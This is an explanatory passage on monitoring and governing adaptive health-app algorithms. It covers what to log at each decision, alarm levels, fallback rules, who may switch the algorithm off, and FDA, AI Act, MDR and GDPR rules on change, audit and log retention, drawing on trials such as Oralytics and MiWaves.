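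### What to log at each decision

Ghosh and colleagues propose testing a log by whether someone who has it and the code can rerun a decision and get the same result. The teams behind Oralytics and MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, recalculated their models from stored data after each update and checked that the results matched.

For the walking app, one record could look like this.

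| Item | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the phone | 3:00 p.m. | The server's time is wrong if the upload is late |
| Context the algorithm used | 1,900 steps, dry, weekday | A later correction would hide what the algorithm had to work with |
| Estimated values | Weather taken from the morning forecast | Readings are often late or missing |
| Probabilities and random seed | A 70%, B 20%, silence 10% | Audits and explanations depend on them |
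| Choice and delivery | Message A, on screen at 3:01 p.m. | A scheduled message may never arrive |
| Response | 640 steps by 4 p.m., reward 1 | The algorithm learns from it |
| Versions | Policy, app code and watch software | A change in any of them can change the result |

In one trial of HeartSteps, the physical activity programme, step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the algorithm used estimates. The system did not log these estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. Researchers could then no longer work out why the algorithm had made the decisions based on them.

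The MiWaves team handled a change better. It found that its software was assigning the wrong time of day to some decisions, corrected the code during the trial, and gave the corrected code a new version number. Analysts can therefore separate the decisions made before the correction from those made after it.

### Which alarms to set

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into three levels. Red problems harm users' experience or make the data less useful, for example when someone receives far too many prompts. They need immediate attention. Yellow problems prevent the algorithm from learning or from using its latest policy. Green problems need only be documented, so that analysts can allow for them later.

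The guidelines deal with technical failures, and their definition of a yellow problem excludes statistical problems such as a change in users' behaviour. A company that adopted only these checks would not notice the park message, because the software would be working as intended. The walking app therefore also needs alarms for statistical problems.

| Alarm | Possible trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
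| Missing data | The share of missing step counts doubles, overall or in one group | Leave the affected records out of learning |
| Extreme probabilities | The chance of silence falls below 10% | Switch to a fixed rule |
| Wrong number of prompts | The number sent does not fit the logged probabilities | Switch to a fixed rule |
| Falling subgroup benefit | A message's estimated effect in one group drops below zero | Investigate, and withdraw the message if the evidence is strong |
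| Unexpected data flow | The app contacts a server that is not on the approved list | Block the transfer, and check whether the law requires a breach notice |
| Reward no longer tracks health | Successes rise while weekly steps stay flat | Stop updating the policy and review the reward |

Comparing the number of prompts scheduled with the number expected can reveal serious faults. Suppose an algorithm decides twice a day whether to prompt each of 25 people, with a 50% chance of a prompt each time. It should schedule about 25 prompts a day, and chance alone would seldom move that number by more than seven. If it schedules five, something has failed. An automatic check like this could have caught the blank schedules in Oralytics.

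The company should also check that each message goes to the right person. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them. As a result, some people received the choice the algorithm had made for someone else. In an app whose messages mention an illness, the same fault could disclose one user's condition to another.

Statistical tests for harm will sometimes raise false alarms by chance. If the company tests five groups every week at the 5% level, it runs 260 tests a year and should expect about 13 false alarms even if no message harms anyone. It could use the 5% level to decide when a person should look at the data, and require much stronger evidence before the software withdraws a message.

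Specific alarms take longer to build but save time later. The Oralytics team had little time before launch and set broad alarms, so its developers spent longer tracing each fault. The MiWaves team built more specific alarms, but it added a warning about low computer memory only after two shortages had crashed the system.

### When to fall back, and who may stop the system

Both trials sent prompts with 50% probability when the algorithm could not choose. This is a good default for harmless messages because people still receive prompts, and analysts can use the data to estimate effects since the probability is known.

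The right fallback depends on the fault. If a nightly update fails, the app can continue with the previous policy. If a message may be harming a group, the company has to remove it, because choosing messages at random would not stop it from being sent. For a warning about low blood sugar, the app should follow a fixed rule written by a clinician, because neither random selection nor sending nothing is acceptable.

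The guidelines describe who should receive alarms, but a company also has to decide who may switch the algorithm off. The copy of the Oralytics registration on mayo.trials.co lists no data monitoring committee, the independent group that can recommend stopping a trial. That is understandable for prompts about toothbrushing. For the walking app, whoever is on duty should be able to switch to the fixed rule without asking permission. Restarting the algorithm should require the agreement of someone whose job does not depend on user numbers, such as a clinical adviser.

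The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it. A clinic that uses such a system must suspend it if the clinic has reason to think it endangers patients. In US research under the Common Rule, a team normally needs the ethics committee's approval before it changes a study, but it may act first to remove an immediate hazard.

### How the law treats change

The maker of an FDA-cleared device must normally file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A learning algorithm would be unworkable if every weekly update counted as such a change, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new filing.

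Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, the maker's plan should describe the proposed changes, set out how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan for the diabetes app could cover weekly updates that keep every probability between 10% and 90%, with a test in each age group before release. It could not cover turning an app that encourages walking into one that adjusts insulin, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

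Under such a plan, the FDA approves the maker's test before any results exist, then relies on the maker to run it and reject updates that fail. This is reasonable if the test measures the right things. If it checked only the average effect, the park message would pass every week.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that it did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The provider must also reduce the risk that the system learns from its own biased outputs. A clinic that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

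If the diabetes app is on the market before August 2028, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply until the app's design changes significantly. The preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent to a substantial modification, so planned learning should not trigger the duties, but adding a new input might.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exact equivalent of the American plan. The maker of a class IIa device must tell its notified body before substantially changing its quality system or the range of devices the system covers. Software also needs a new product identifier when a change affects its performance, safety or interpretation of data. The Regulation gives new or modified algorithms as an example, but doesn't specify whether a bandit's weekly update counts as one. The maker should agree on this with its notified body before launch.

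### A worked case: adding heart rate to the walking app

Suppose the walking company wants to read heart rate from users' watches, so that the app does not prompt people who are already exercising.

| Duty | Does it reopen? | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Yes | Show that heart rate adds something the step count does not |
| Permission | Yes | Ask EU users for explicit consent, and keep the old version for those who refuse |
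| Impact assessment | Yes | Review it, because the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes |
| Notice and explanations | Yes, before collection starts | Add heart rate to the list of inputs and to the reasons the app gives |
| Fairness audit | Yes | Compare missing readings by skin tone, and results for people with and without a watch |
| Monitoring | Yes | Set alarms for missing pulse readings and log the watch's software version |
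| Device filing | Probably not | Check that the advertising still makes no medical claim |
| AI Act high-risk duties | No, unless the app infers emotion | Record what the app calculates from the pulse |

The project may end at the first row. The steps a person took in the past ten minutes already show whether they are walking or running, so heart rate would help mainly with cycling, swimming and similar exercise.

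If the company goes ahead, it should first compare the two versions on randomly chosen users who have consented. Suppose 40% of decisions lead to a walk with the old version and the company hopes for 42% with the new one. It would then need about 9,500 decisions for each version, which would take at least 19 days with 500 users on each. If 100 of those 500 belong to a minority, detecting the same gain among them would take at least 95 days. The company will therefore be tempted to release the new version to everyone long before it knows how well it works for the minority.

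The legal duties for a health app that collects pulse data depend on how the company uses the data. If developers later use it to estimate stress, the app may become an emotion recognition system and take on further duties. This might happen without any visible change to the watch or the consent screen, so the company should review each new inference as well as each new input.

Adding the same input to the diabetes app could require a new FDA filing unless an approved plan already covers the change. The maker would also have to find out whether its notified body needs to assess the change.

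### Self-assessment and outside audit

So far the company has been checking its own work. Privacy International's *Is Your Doctor an App Now?*, published on 26 November 2026, argues that health systems should not rely on such self-checks when they recommend private companies' apps to patients. The campaign group produced the study with C-HELP, which has been analysing the privacy policies and data sharing of popular Indian telemedicine apps, and Just Treatment, which campaigns for a publicly owned National Health Service (Privacy International, *Whose business is your healthcare?*).

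The study reviewed how India, Indonesia, Thailand and the UK assess digital health tools in public healthcare. It covered medical device regulation and health technology assessment, in which a health system decides whether a treatment is worth using. It found that patients' interests may come second to institutions' wish for efficiency and companies' commercial goals. It also found that countries need better ways to assess safety and quality, especially for tools that appear to have a trusted institution's backing.

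Its six recommendations for a more thorough assessment system cover who should decide, what evidence they need, what they should assess, who should take part, how decisions stay relevant, and how to sustain the system. Keeping decisions relevant is the hardest of these for an adaptive algorithm, because the diabetes app that a health service assessed in January may be using a different policy by June.

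Privacy International and its partners campaign on these issues, and a review of procedures can't show how often the tools harm patients. But the gap they describe does exist, since notified bodies in the EU audit the makers of higher-risk devices at least once a year, while nobody outside the company has to examine the walking app.

A team that monitors its own algorithm knows the system and can respond quickly. The Oralytics team restarted a crashed service by the next day, which an annual auditor could not have done. It also discovered and published that many of its prompts had arrived after people had already brushed their teeth. But these were university researchers, whose careers benefit from publishing such findings. A company whose users are walking more on average has little reason to look for a group that is walking less, and even less reason to disclose it.

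Outside auditors see the system only occasionally, small companies may struggle to pay them, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company may avoid upsetting it. The company should therefore run the daily alarms, while an outside auditor checks at intervals whether they work. The auditor could replay a random sample of decisions, recalculate the effect in each group, and feed in false data to see whether an alarm goes off. A health service could require this audit before it recommends an app, and again after each redesign.

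### Keeping logs for accountability or deleting them for privacy

Auditors need detailed logs, but months of recorded times, contexts and responses reveal a lot about a person. The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its purpose. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. This minimum does not apply to the walking app.

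The more the algorithm explores, the sooner the company can find problems and delete its logs. If the app withholds messages only 1% of the time, detecting the minority's loss takes 11 months, so deleting the logs after six months would destroy the evidence before anyone could find the harm.

The company can also delete detailed data in stages. An analyst can estimate a message's effect in a group, with a confidence interval, from only two numbers for each person, the number of decisions they had and the total of their weighted results. The company could keep those two numbers and delete the times, step counts and individual responses after, for example, three months. It could no longer explain old messages to users after that, and it should say so in its notice.

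Deletion requests are harder to reconcile with auditing. In the earlier example of twenty people, the app was sending message B 9% of the time before one woman withdrew. If the company deletes her response, an auditor who replays the remaining data will get 12%, and the log will appear wrong. Keeping the old totals would explain the difference but could reveal how she responded.

The GDPR does not let a company refuse to delete data just because it might be useful in an audit. The company may keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, and researchers may keep data if deletion would seriously impair their study. The walking company could avoid most of the conflict by having an auditor replay each month's decisions soon after the month ends. The auditor would record that the results matched and which software version produced them. This record contains no personal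 data, so the company can keep it after deleting the woman's responses and the old totals.
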